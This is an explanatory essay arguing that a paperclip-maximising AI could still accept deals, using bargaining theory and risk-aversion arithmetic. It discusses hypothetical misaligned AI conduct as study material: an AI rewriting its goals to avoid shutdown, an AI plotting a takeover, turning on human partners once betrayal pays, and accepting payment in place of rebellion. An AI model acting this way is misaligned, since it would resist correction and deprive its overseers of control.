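# Does Maximising a Fixed Goal Rule Out Compromise?

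## The claim that a fixed goal rules out compromise

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent, usually an artificial intelligence (AI), that values only the number of paperclips in existence. Writers on AI use it to think about how a very capable system would behave if its goal had no connection with human welfare. Some use staples, thumbtacks or digits of pi instead, with much the same reasoning. Readers can easily conclude from these examples that nobody could ever bargain with such an agent.

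Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both need steel, energy and room for factories. Any steel used for staples can't be used for paperclips, and neither maximiser values the other's product. If they are about equally strong, and a fight would ruin much of the steel, could they agree to divide it?

*Values handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length from a very similar story by the essayist Scott Alexander. A paperclip AI built by humans meets a thumbtack AI built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy. Alexander thinks they would have good reasons not to fight. Either might lose everything, and war would use up resources that could have gone into production. The winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might wreck the whole universe. If both could foresee who would win, fighting would also have little point. They could instead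 sign a treaty that gives each of them half the universe. Or, if they trusted each other and the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of victory, they could both rewrite themselves as one successor whose goal is a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

Alexander's two machines come to terms without either learning to care about the other's product for its own sake beforehand. The contrary view rests on an inference that runs roughly like this:

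1. The agent values only paperclips.
2. It will not change what it values.
3. It always prefers more paperclips to fewer.
4. Therefore it will not settle for less than everything.

The first three steps are a fair description of a paperclip maximiser, though step 2 needs a qualification. Step 4 does not follow from them, and explaining why requires a few terms.

### Goals, maximisers and deals

A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip-making AI that tries to become more intelligent only because a more intelligent machine will eventually make more paperclips. It values steel and electricity for the same reason. Most deals are about instrumental things like these.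 The staple maximiser asks its rival to give up some steel, which the rival can do without giving up its interest in paperclips.

A maximiser picks whichever available option it expects to yield the most of what it values. Given a choice between a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day and one that makes 800, a paperclip maximiser takes the first, even though it would prefer a factory making a million if one were available. When the results are uncertain, it goes by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. An even chance of 100 paperclips or none has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 paperclips.

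A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers options with a higher expected number. The simplest one for this agent sets utility equal to the total number of paperclips. A world with 60 paperclips then scores 60, whether or not it also contains a billion staples. Staples matter to the agent only because their steel could have been made into paperclips. The function also gives no bonus for getting everything, so if the most paperclips possible is 100, a world with 99 scores almost as high.

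In a trade, each side gives up something for something it values more. The paperclip maximiser, for example, might swap a mine whose ore suits staples for one whose ore suits paperclips. In a compromise, each side accepts less than it would get by winning outright. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two camps racing to control the first AI with general human-like abilities. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. The two camps could stop racing and agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. Neither camp would get the world it wants, but on Tomasik's numbers both would do better than they could expect from racing.

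### Three meanings of "uncompromising"

People who call a maximiser uncompromising may mean that it keeps its final goal whatever anyone says to it (goal-keeping), that it cares about nothing else (single-mindedness), or that it accepts nothing short of total victory (holding out). A paperclip maximiser has the first two traits. The inference that it must also have the third relies solely on using the word "uncompromising" for all three.

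The stock example of an agent protecting its goals is Gandhi refusing a pill. As erratio, a contributor to LessWrong, describes it, Gandhi is a perfect pacifist, and the pill would make murder seem acceptable to him while leaving his other values alone. He would have no complaint after taking it, but he refuses because, by his present values, a future in which he kills people is terrible. Miller and colleagues apply the same test to a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably reject the switch. Bostrom (2012) makes the general argument in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

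An agent that refuses to change what it wants can still accept a deal that gives it only part of what it wants. The historical Gandhi negotiated with the British and signed a pact with the viceroy in 1931 without becoming any less of a pacifist.

Goal-keeping is also less absolute than the pill suggests. erratio goes on to ask about harder cases, in which a serial killer is hiding under Gandhi's bed, or in which only Gandhi could kill a researcher who is about to finish a dangerous AI. If what Gandhi wants is as little killing in the world as possible, the pill might now serve his goal. (If he has a rule against killing with his own hands, he will still refuse, but such a rule is a side constraint and a maximiser of the plain sort has none.)

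The machine version of this exception involves a bargain. In a story told by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but sees that it would break the promise once the danger had passed, and that they would guess this. So it rewrites its own utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they turned it off. The story follows the rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off, as judged by its current function. Bostrom similarly allows that an agent that would lose good deals because nobody trusts it might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so.

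Step 2 needs this qualification, which also creates a problem for the inference as a whole. The agent guards its goal because doing so normally yields more paperclips, so it will alter the goal when altering it yields more. It has the same reason to accept an offer of steel when accepting would yield more paperclips.

The maximiser seems so alien because it is single-minded. If Anyone Builds It's *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* uses the example of an AI that maximises cubes. Enough reflection and philosophical argument could probably persuade a human with such a useless pursuit to take up something more meaningful. They could not persuade the cube maximiser, because it is not looking for meaning or happiness.

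Miller and colleagues imagine a powerful paperclip maximiser that is about to use the atoms of your body but lets you argue against this. If it has made an error in its mathematics, you can point that out. Otherwise, they ask, what could you say that would matter to it, apart from a reason why saving you would eventually result in more paperclips? An offer to trade is such a reason. Telling the machine that you are conscious and want to live would not sway it, but offering it the output of the only wire mill for a thousand miles would. A fixed goal therefore makes moral appeals useless but does not rule out bargaining.

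Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion about humans. He argues that a compromise can be worth making even for someone who gives no moral weight to what the other party wants, or is uneasy about it.

A more extreme case comes from Jessica Taylor's *Non superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*, which borrows from the blogger Mencius Moldbug an alien called Fnargl, who comes to Earth for a thousand years to collect gold. No weapon can hurt him, he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, and he cares about humans as little as humans care about bacteria. Moldbug concludes that Fnargl would still do better to run a normal economy and tax it in gold than to force everyone into the gold mines. Miners need food and shovels, and they would dig faster with mechanical excavators, which somebody has to build. Fnargl would also want fair courts and tax rates known in advance, because people produce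 more when they can plan and are not afraid of being killed.

Taylor calls it speculative to conclude that Fnargl's interests match ours, and she thinks the arrangement depends on his needing people. A superintelligent AI could pursue its goal without human help and would have a motive to stop humans from competing with it for resources. Fnargl's regime is also not a compromise between equals, since he grants his subjects only what benefits him. Still, he does not try to turn the whole planet into a gold mine, even though it would be hard to invent a more single-minded creature.

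The remaining option is to hold out, and here step 4 does not follow from step 3. Step 3 is that the agent prefers the larger of any two quantities of paperclips, while step 4 depends on what it can expect if it refuses a deal. Let T be the number of paperclips it could make with all the steel, and R the number it can expect if it refuses every deal. Step 4 holds only if R is greater than every share smaller than T, which means R must be as large as T. The agent would have to be certain of winning all the steel without destroying any of it. In the opening example, a fight could be lost and would destroy some of the steel. Suppose all the steel would make 100 paperclips, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it and give each side an even chance of the rest. Refusing is then worth an expected 40 paperclips, and an equal split is worth 50. The preference in step 3 therefore leads the agent to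 accept the split.

The inference therefore lacks the premise that the agent can have everything if it refuses to compromise. With that premise the conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the agent's power rather than on its goal being fixed. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* makes the argument with this premise. It addresses people who hope that a paperclip maximiser would keep humans on as trading partners, with each side specialising in what it does relatively best. Trade would produce some paperclips, but taking the humans apart and replacing them with optimised paperclip-producers would produce more. The agent will keep searching until it finds that policy, and will therefore turn down the trade.

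### A paperclip maximiser on a wage

Some people who write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want, describe a much more peaceful arrangement. A human hires a paperclip maximiser and pays it a wage. The machine does the job properly and spends its wages on paperclips. Both get what they want, although they agree on nothing important.

An AI might do what someone wants because it wants the same things or because it gets something in return. Those who favour paying AIs wages think shared values are far harder to bring about, since small errors in copying human values could have large effects in a powerful system. They add that an AI with the right to own property would have little reason to seize the world, because it could buy what it wanted. An extraordinarily skilled AI would also earn very high wages. A plot to take over might fail or be discovered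 too early, and each ally the plotter recruits raises the risk of discovery. Fighting also tends to destroy wealth that trade would preserve.

This seems to be a sound counterexample to step 4, since the hired machine satisfies steps 1 to 3 in full and still settles for a wage. It is weaker as a forecast, because it requires a legal system that can hold the machine to its contracts, employers with something worth offering, and a machine that cannot do better by taking what it wants.

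Bostrom describes what happens when the last of these conditions no longer holds. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would turn on its partners immediately. He offers this as a warning against relying on instrumental motives for safety, and it is a serious one. But the AI in his example follows the same rule as the one working for a wage, and an agent that refused to accept less than everything it wanted would never have cooperated.

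### Who makes the inference

Few authors state the inference outright, and it would be unfair to attribute it to the best-known ones. Bostrom lists missing out on beneficial deals as one reason for an agent to change its goals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to leave its utility function alone if it is by far the most powerful agent around, but to start modifying it once a few other agents are powerful enough that how they treat the AI matters. The cube maximiser example at If Anyone Builds It shows only that a certain kind of persuasion doesn't work on some agents. The inference is mostly implicit, drawn by readers who learn that no argument will persuade the machine and conclude that no offer will either.

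The plainest statements of this claim come from informal online debate, sometimes from people who doubt that real AI systems will be maximisers at all. On this view, a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser are bound to be deadly enemies, because only one of them can fill the universe with its product. The same goes for a maker of metal paperclips and a maker of plastic ones, and even for two versions of one program if the older maximises blue paperclips and the newer red ones. The agents' ideal outcomes do conflict, since no universe can be full of both products, but that doesn't determine what each agent can actually get. Others in the same debate have replied that the red and blue maximisers might agree on a universe that is 70% one colour and 30% the other.

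Those who expect war also argue that any alliance between such agents would soon collapse, because each intends to destroy the others eventually and would gain by striking first. They may well be right, but their argument is about whether the agents could trust each other, and anyone who makes it has already granted that the agents might all want the deal.

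## How a maximiser decides whether to accept a deal

With a few simplifying assumptions, a maximiser's choice between accepting an offer and refusing it fits into one line of algebra.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both claim the same stock of steel. Let p be the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning a fight over it, and c the fraction of the steel that the fight would destroy. If it fights, it has a chance p of ending up with the fraction 1 − c of the stock, and otherwise it gets nothing, so its expected share is p(1 − c). Now the staple maximiser offers it a share a, and it thinks its rival will honour the offer with probability q. If a broken bargain would leave it with nothing, the offer is worth q × a, and it accepts when

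q × a ≥ p(1 − c).

(When the two sides are equal it is indifferent and might do either.)

The inequality can be measured in steel rather than paperclips because this agent's utility is linear in resources. Every unit of steel makes the same number of paperclips, so converting steel into paperclips would only multiply both sides by the same number. The agent is also risk-neutral in resources, so it is indifferent between a sure 50 units and an even chance of 100 or none. An agent that valued each extra unit either less or more than the last would value the same deal differently.

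Suppose the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser could fight over 900 units of steel. The paperclip maximiser has a 2/3 chance of winning, the staple maximiser has a 1/3 chance, and fighting would destroy 10% of the steel. The winner would get 810 units, so the paperclip maximiser can expect 540 units from fighting and the staple maximiser 270. If the paperclip maximiser fully trusts its rival, it will accept a deal that gives it at least 540 units and turn down anything less.

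Distrust raises the minimum number of units the paperclip maximiser will accept. If it gives the deal only a 90% chance of holding, it needs 600 units, since 0.9 × 600 = 540. At 60% it needs all 900. It would then look like the maximiser of popular imagination, which accepts nothing less than everything, but it would be demanding everything because it doubts its rival's promises. If someone could guarantee the deal, it would accept 540. These figures assume that a broken deal leaves it with nothing, which is rather pessimistic. If it could still expect 270 units after a betrayal, then at 90% trust it would accept 570 units instead of 600.

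The p in the inequality is the chance of winning in the end, not present strength, so an agent that expects to grow stronger should ask for more than its current position suggests. Tomasik compares this with a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that. He applies the same reasoning to the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, which he thinks is small but could grow a great deal, so he would not want it to compromise early for too little. In the steel example, a staple maximiser that expected its chance of winning to rise from a third to a half would want at least 405 units rather than 270, even though its goal had not changed.

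### The bargaining range

The disagreement point is what each side can expect without an agreement, which here is 540 units of steel for the paperclip maximiser and 270 for the staple maximiser. Those add up to 810, while a peaceful division shares out all 900. The staple maximiser needs at least 270, which leaves at most 630 for its rival. Any peaceful split that gives the paperclip maximiser between 540 and 630 units is therefore acceptable to both. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width of 90 units equals the amount of steel that a fight would destroy.

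The best-known statement of this result comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war at all when war is costly and both sides know it. He imagined two states, A and B, dividing something that could go entirely to A, entirely to B, or anywhere in between. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and both pay a cost. A will then prefer any peaceful share larger than p minus its own cost of fighting. B will prefer any division in which A's share is smaller than p plus B's cost. As long as fighting costs both of them something, there is a gap between these two limits, and every division inside the gap is better for both than war. (Fearon credits an earlier paper by James Morrow with introducing the idea of a bargaining range.)

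In his own illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. The steel example works the same way. If fighting destroyed nothing, the paperclip maximiser could expect to win 600 units. The destruction lowers its expected winnings by 60 units and its rival's by 30, so both do better with a deal that gives the maximiser between 600 − 60 = 540 and 600 + 30 = 630 units.

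Fearon criticised an assumption about states that closely resembles the one about maximisers. Many scholars thought that two rational states could reach a deadlock, with no agreement that both preferred to war, if each expected the benefits of fighting to outweigh the costs. Fearon replied that war should be compared with a possible settlement rather than with the status quo. A state that expects to gain from war may gain more from a settlement that reflects how the war would probably go. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser with no steel would fight for an expected 540 units if the alternative were nothing, but a settlement might give it 585.

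The result rests on three assumptions, none of which is a problem for these two agents. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same expected value, and agents with linear utility do not. The prize must be divisible, as steel is. Fearon also asked why bargaining still fails so often. His answers concern what the parties know and whether they can commit to a deal, and they assume that the range exists.

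One division in the range that is particularly easy to find gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which here is 600 units for the paperclip maximiser and 300 for the staple maximiser. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory of conflict, that both sides do better with this split than by fighting. The maximisers need to agree on the odds, but neither has to know how much a war would cost the other, since the split is better for both whenever fighting costs them anything.

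This division ignores need and merit. Tomasik concedes that bargains of this kind weight each party by its power, which offends most people's sense of fairness, and he sees no way to avoid this.

### Where in the range they settle

The range leaves open how the two sides divide the 90 units that peace saves. The mathematician John Nash gave the most famous answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He set out conditions that a reasonable settlement between two rational bargainers should meet, and proved that only one formula meets them. Under this formula, the bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

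In the steel example the products come out as follows.

| Paperclip maximiser gets | Staple maximiser gets | Gains over fighting | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 360 | 0 and 90 | 0 |
| 570 | 330 | 30 and 60 | 1,800 |
| 585 | 315 | 45 and 45 | 2,025 |
| 600 | 300 | 60 and 30 | 1,800 |
| 630 | 270 | 90 and 0 | 0 |

Nash's solution therefore gives 585 units of steel to paperclips and 315 to staples. Each side gets what it could expect from fighting, plus half the steel the fight would have destroyed.

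The conditions are less arbitrary than the formula looks. Nash required that the bargainers never settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally, because he assumed that they are equally skilled at bargaining. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. The solution also can't depend on the units either side uses to measure its utility. This matters here because there is no common scale for comparing the value of a paperclip to one agent with the value of a staple to the other. If the staple maximiser counted staples in boxes of a hundred, every product in the table would be a hundredth as large, and the largest would still be in the same row.

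The steel case requires only part of this argument. The two agents can gain any two amounts that add up to 90 or less, so their positions are the same, and any rule that wastes nothing and treats them alike gives each 45. Nash's proof turns lopsided cases into symmetrical ones. He rescales the two utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. He then shows that no available deal has gains adding up to more than 2, and draws a symmetrical square that contains every available deal. In the square, the answer has to be 1 each. Removing the deals that weren't available doesn't change the answer, because of the condition about striking out unchosen deals.

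*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses a different set of four conditions and derives a different solution, the only one that satisfies them. A rational agent could therefore propose a division other than 585. A maximiser would not insist on 585 either, and would accept 541 if that were the best it could get, since 541 is still more than 540.

Tomasik also notes that every division in the range is an equilibrium. Once one side has fixed its demand, the other does best to ask for exactly what remains, because asking for less would get it less and asking for more would ruin the deal. The result can depend on who makes the offer. According to Baliga and Sjöström, if one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and each knows the other's position, the side that receives the offer gets the smallest share it prefers to war. A paperclip maximiser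 would get about 540 units if it received the offer and could get about 630 if it made the offer.

Nash's formula also, awkwardly, gives the weaker agent a reason to threaten a more destructive war. The paperclip maximiser's share is p(1 − c) + c/2, so as c grows, the odds of winning matter less and the division moves towards equality. If the fight would destroy 40% of the steel instead of 10%, the paperclip maximiser could expect only 360 units from fighting and the staple maximiser only 180. Dividing the steel saved by not fighting equally would then leave them with 540 and 360. The staple maximiser would get 45 units more than it would if the fight destroyed only 10%.

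Nash's original paper covered only situations in which neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so it left out cases such as two machines that might go to war. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. Fearon and Tomasik use the expected result of a fight as the disagreement point, which assumes that the parties would fight if talks failed.

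A maximiser may also accept a deal it is not glad of, such as one made under threat. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't care about it. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob agrees, he does better than if Alice had carried out the threat, but worse than if she had never been there. A maximiser in Bob's place would agree whenever agreeing was the better of its remaining options, unless it expected that giving in would invite more threats.

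### Other sources of gain

So far the whole surplus has come from steel that a fight would have destroyed. Tomasik's essay describes several other ways two agents with unrelated goals can both gain, and some of them work even when fighting would destroy nothing.

A deal can benefit both parties when they value particular resources differently. Tomasik imagines a race between paperclip maximisers and eudaimonia maximisers, who want to fill the universe with happy minds. The paperclip maximisers need planets with iron and carbon to make steel, while the eudaimonia maximisers need stars to power the computers that would run the happy minds. A risk-neutral agent values a chance p of winning everything as much as a guaranteed fraction p of everything. So, he suggests, one can think of each side as already owning a share of the stars and planets equal to its chance of winning. The paperclip maximisers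 would then trade their stars for the other side's planets.

A variant of the steel example shows how large this gain might be. Suppose fighting destroys nothing, but 600 of the 900 units are an alloy that suits paperclips and the other 300 are an alloy that suits staples. Each agent makes one unit of product from each unit of its preferred alloy and half a unit from each unit of the other.

If the paperclip maximiser won everything, it would make 600 + 150 = 750 units of paperclips, so a 2/3 chance of winning gives it an expected 500. The staple maximiser would make 300 + 300 = 600 units of staples if it won, so its 1/3 chance gives it an expected 200. If each instead takes the alloy that suits it, they make 600 and 300 units. Each gets 100 units more than it would expect from competing for everything, so the deal serves both their goals.

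Nash's worked example is a barter of the same kind. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, and each puts his own value on every object. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife in return. The total value of Bill's possessions rises from 12 to 24 by his own valuation, and Jack's rises from 6 to 11 by his.

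Forethought adds other differences that leave room for trade, such as caring about different regions of space, being more or less patient, and having different attitudes to risks that nobody can remove. In the essay's example, a multi-millionaire wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some museums and sentimental owners won't sell, but he might still acquire most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other owners would rather have his money and his obsession makes him unusually willing to buy.

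Tomasik also considers products that serve both sides. His paperclip maximiser has twice the power of its rival, a staple maximiser, so dividing the 900 units of resources by power alone would give the paperclip maximiser 600 and the staple maximiser 300. If someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside it, the staple maximiser can offer to include them, which it would not normally do, in return for more than 300 units.

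Tomasik gives no figures, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose again that fighting destroys nothing, and that each unit of steel made into the new staples also yields half a unit of paperclips. If the staple maximiser gets 400 units of steel instead of 300, it makes 400 units of staples with 200 units of paperclips inside them. Its rival makes another 500 units of paperclips from the remaining steel, which brings the total to 700, compared with the 600 it could expect from fighting. Under Nash's formula, each gets 450 units of steel, and together they produce 450 units of staples and 675 of paperclips. The staple maximiser gets half of the steel, despite having only a one-in-three chance of winning it in a fight, because it controls a process that its rival wants it to use.

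Forethought uses the term "hybrid goods" for products that satisfy more than one set of values at once. For example, some moral philosophers think only pleasure makes a life go well, and others also count things like wisdom. A society whose members were both blissful and wise might give each camp nearly everything it wanted from the same resources.

Finally, some agents want things that take very few resources to provide. Tomasik's example is an egoist who would like a single immortal copy of herself, with perhaps five or ten backups, and has no particular use for the rest of the universe. Suppose she has a 1% chance of winning a struggle to control everything. If others agree to give her what she wants in return for her cooperation, and the deal has a 90% chance of holding, her chance of immortality rises from 1% to 90%. Tomasik thinks people who mainly want the human race to survive on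 Earth are in a similar position, since that would take hardly any resources on a cosmic scale.

Even a strict paperclip maximiser could agree to such a bargain if it gained more paperclips from what the other party offered than it lost by making the concession. Forethought gives a much larger hypothetical example, in which people with fairly ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much happiness in existence as possible, take every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

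Deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the two camps in Tomasik's race to build a powerful AI, gain from compromise in another way. He scores each camp's outcomes from 0 for defeat to 100 for victory. With even odds, racing gives each camp an expected score of 50. He guesses that a compromise would guarantee each a score of about 60. The two scores add up to more than 100 because the welfarists can choose ways of reducing suffering that sacrifice little of what the ecologists value. For instance, they could keep some examples of every species, or replace some animals with robots or simulations that do not suffer. He also imagines a dispute over a training method that causes robots to suffer, in which the legislature reaches a similar compromise. It lets a company keep using the method, but only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need.

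When the odds are uneven, the stronger camp gets more, though not everything. Tomasik works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. For simplicity, he assumes that if the welfarists score W, the ecologists can score at most 100 − W²/100. The ecologists therefore lose less from early concessions than from later ones. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' maximum by one point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers that maximum by 19.

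The disagreement point is 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. Nash's solution therefore maximises

(W − 20) × (20 − W²/100).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3W² − 40W − 2,000 = 0, whose positive root is W = 33⅓. The welfarists therefore get about 33.3 and the ecologists about 88.9. (Tomasik gets about 34 and 88 by reading from a table that goes up in steps of two.) The welfarists had a one-in-five chance of winning, and the deal gives them a third of what total victory would have been worth to them. The ecologists give up about 11 of the 100 points they would have had from total victory, and they no longer face a 20% risk of losing everything.

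However, these camps can satisfy their most important concerns first, so unlike linear maximisers, they care less about each further bit of control. When two agents with linear goals compete for one uniform resource, neither has a part of it that it values less than the rest and could easily give up. A deal between them needs some other source of gain, which doesn't always exist.

### When no deal helps both sides

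If fighting in the original example destroyed none of the 900 units, the paperclip maximiser could expect 600 units from a fight and the staple maximiser 300. The only split both would accept is then 600 to 300, and neither gains anything by agreeing to it. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that two risk-neutral agents with mutually exclusive goals are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a gamble on everything at the same odds.

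A side that is indifferent between the deal and a fight could still accept the deal, but the slightest doubt about whether the other will keep its word will make it prefer to fight. If a fight would destroy even 1% of the steel, there is again a range of deals that both sides could accept, from 594 to 603 units. Two factions capable of fighting over a planet would probably do at least that much damage.

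Forethought is pessimistic about trade between agents of roughly this type. Its essay calls mutual gains from trade "especially unlikely" if the prevailing moral views are linear in resources and do not discount the future, so that a benefit in a billion years counts as much as one today. A hybrid good designed to satisfy two such views is possible in principle, but it would probably be a poor use of resources by either standard, because each view is likely to have a very specific best way to turn matter into value.

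Parties with similar views may even have less to trade than parties with dissimilar ones. Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters most, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship two at once. Claudia cares mainly about the environment, so either of them could probably strike a better bargain with her. Two machines that maximise paperclips of different colours are in the same position as Annie and Bob.

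This seems right, but the essay's comparison is with a world where each view keeps its own resources and uses them as it likes. If the paperclip maximiser already held 600 units securely and the staple maximiser 300, they would have nothing to exchange. However, two agents that still have to settle who gets what can save the resources they would lose by fighting. In the original 900-unit example, that saving is the entire surplus from a deal.

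Agents with exactly opposed goals have no bargaining range. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible. Let N be the number of paperclips they can expect if they fight. The maximiser gains only from a deal that leads to more than N, and the minimiser only from one that leads to fewer, so no deal benefits both.

A more destructive war made a deal easier to reach with the staple maximiser, but it doesn't help with the minimiser. If a war would ruin a tenth of the steel, the minimiser counts that as a benefit. Each agent would accept any deal that improved its position, but any such deal would worsen the other's position by just as much.

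This kind of opposition is much rarer than ordinary rivalry over materials. Tomasik expects some room for gains wherever two sets of values are not complete opposites, and even bitter opponents usually agree about something. He quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord about charities that campaign for and against gun control, or for and against abortion. Much of their spending cancels out, so Ord suggested that opposing charities could each divert some of their funds to a cause that both support, such as aid to poor countries. The money would do some good without changing the balance of the campaign. The paperclip maximiser and the paperclip minimiser have no shared cause to fund, because neither cares about anything except paperclips.

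## How attitudes to risk set a maximiser's price

The paperclip maximiser in the steel example valued every unit of steel equally, but its goal doesn't require that. An agent that cares only about paperclips could value each further unit of steel less than the last, or more. All of these agents would prefer more paperclips to fewer, and moral arguments would sway none of them. Yet one might sell an even chance of ruling the universe for a few hundred dollars, while another might demand nearly everything in return.

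To compare their prices, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of seizing all the resources and gets nothing if it fails. Assume for now that the fight destroys nothing. Set the agent's utility at 0 for having nothing and 1 for having everything. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.5, and the agent's price is the smallest guaranteed share with a utility of at least 0.5.

A risk-neutral agent, whose utility rises in proportion to its resources, will settle for half of all resources. If utility rises with the square root of resources, each unit adds less than the last, so the agent is risk-averse and will settle for a quarter, because √0.25 = 0.5. If utility rises with the square of resources, each unit adds more than the last, so the agent is risk-seeking and needs about 71%, because 0.71² ≈ 0.5.

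Diminishing returns can come from the agent's goal or from the world. An agent might value the billionth paperclip less than the first. Or it might value them all equally but find that each extra dollar buys fewer, because it has already used the best ore. Mako Yass's *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024) gives the second as a general reason to expect most agents to be risk-averse, since they take the best opportunities first and are left with worse ones.

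The risk-averse agent maximises expected utility just as the others do. It turns down gambles because the extra winnings would add little utility, not because it is timid. Strictly speaking, agents with different utility functions may have different goals, but an agent with any of these curves can care only about paperclips and never change its mind. People rely on those two conditions when they infer that a paperclip maximiser can't compromise.

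### A price of $394

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies this to a company that offers resources to a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) in return for not rebelling. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources and has an even chance of taking over the universe, the company has to offer it more than half the universe. That would be a terrible deal, and an AI with so much might soon be able to take the rest. The AI also might not believe the offer.

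A risk-neutral AI would demand a lot even for a small favour. Suppose the company wants the AI to settle a conjecture that matters for safety, and doing so would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return.

They recommend trying to give AIs a different utility function. Their main example, with w standing for the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, is

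u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Utility is 0 with no wealth, about 0.63 at $100, 0.86 at $200 and 0.98 at $400. It never reaches 1, so even unlimited wealth is only slightly better than $800.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and ends up with nothing if it fails. The company offers it x dollars to cooperate, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the company will pay. Rebelling has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5, however much the universe is worth. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI therefore cooperates if

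0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which simplifies to x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. Rounded up, the price is $394. For the conjecture, the same AI would want $1.99.

If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, the $394 lump sum is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, that wage comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what leading AI companies charged for their best models in 2026.

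The $394 allows for a 49% chance that the company won't pay, so it can't fairly be compared with the risk-neutral agent's half of everything. The table gives each agent's price with and without that risk. Each agent's chance of winning is 50% throughout.

| Utility function | Price if payment is certain | Price if payment has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Square of resources | 71% of everything | 99% of everything |
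| Straight line | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| Square root of resources | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| 1 − e^(−0.000001w) | about $693,000 | about $3.93 million |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | about $70 | about $394 |

The square-root agent is risk-averse too, but it still demands most of the universe when it doubts that the company will keep its promise. The exponential agents accept little because their utility has a ceiling and a modest sum takes them close to it. If utility had no ceiling, a large enough prize would make the AI rebel, whatever the company offered and however slim the AI's chances.

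The fourth row describes a much less risk-averse agent, with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller. Thornley and MacAskill put its price at about $3.94 million, which is the rounded $394 multiplied by 10,000. The agent seems almost risk-neutral in everyday choices, and is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Even with the universe at stake, it would accept about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day's work from a superintelligent AI would be worth far more than that.

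Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, it cooperates, since theft has an expected utility of only 0.09. With a coefficient of 0.1, it steals, since theft has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperation at most 0.51.

Thornley and MacAskill admit that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks silly, but they argue that even a clever AI would find no inconsistency in this preference to correct. The AI satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can lead it to a sure loss through a series of trades, each of which it prefers to make.

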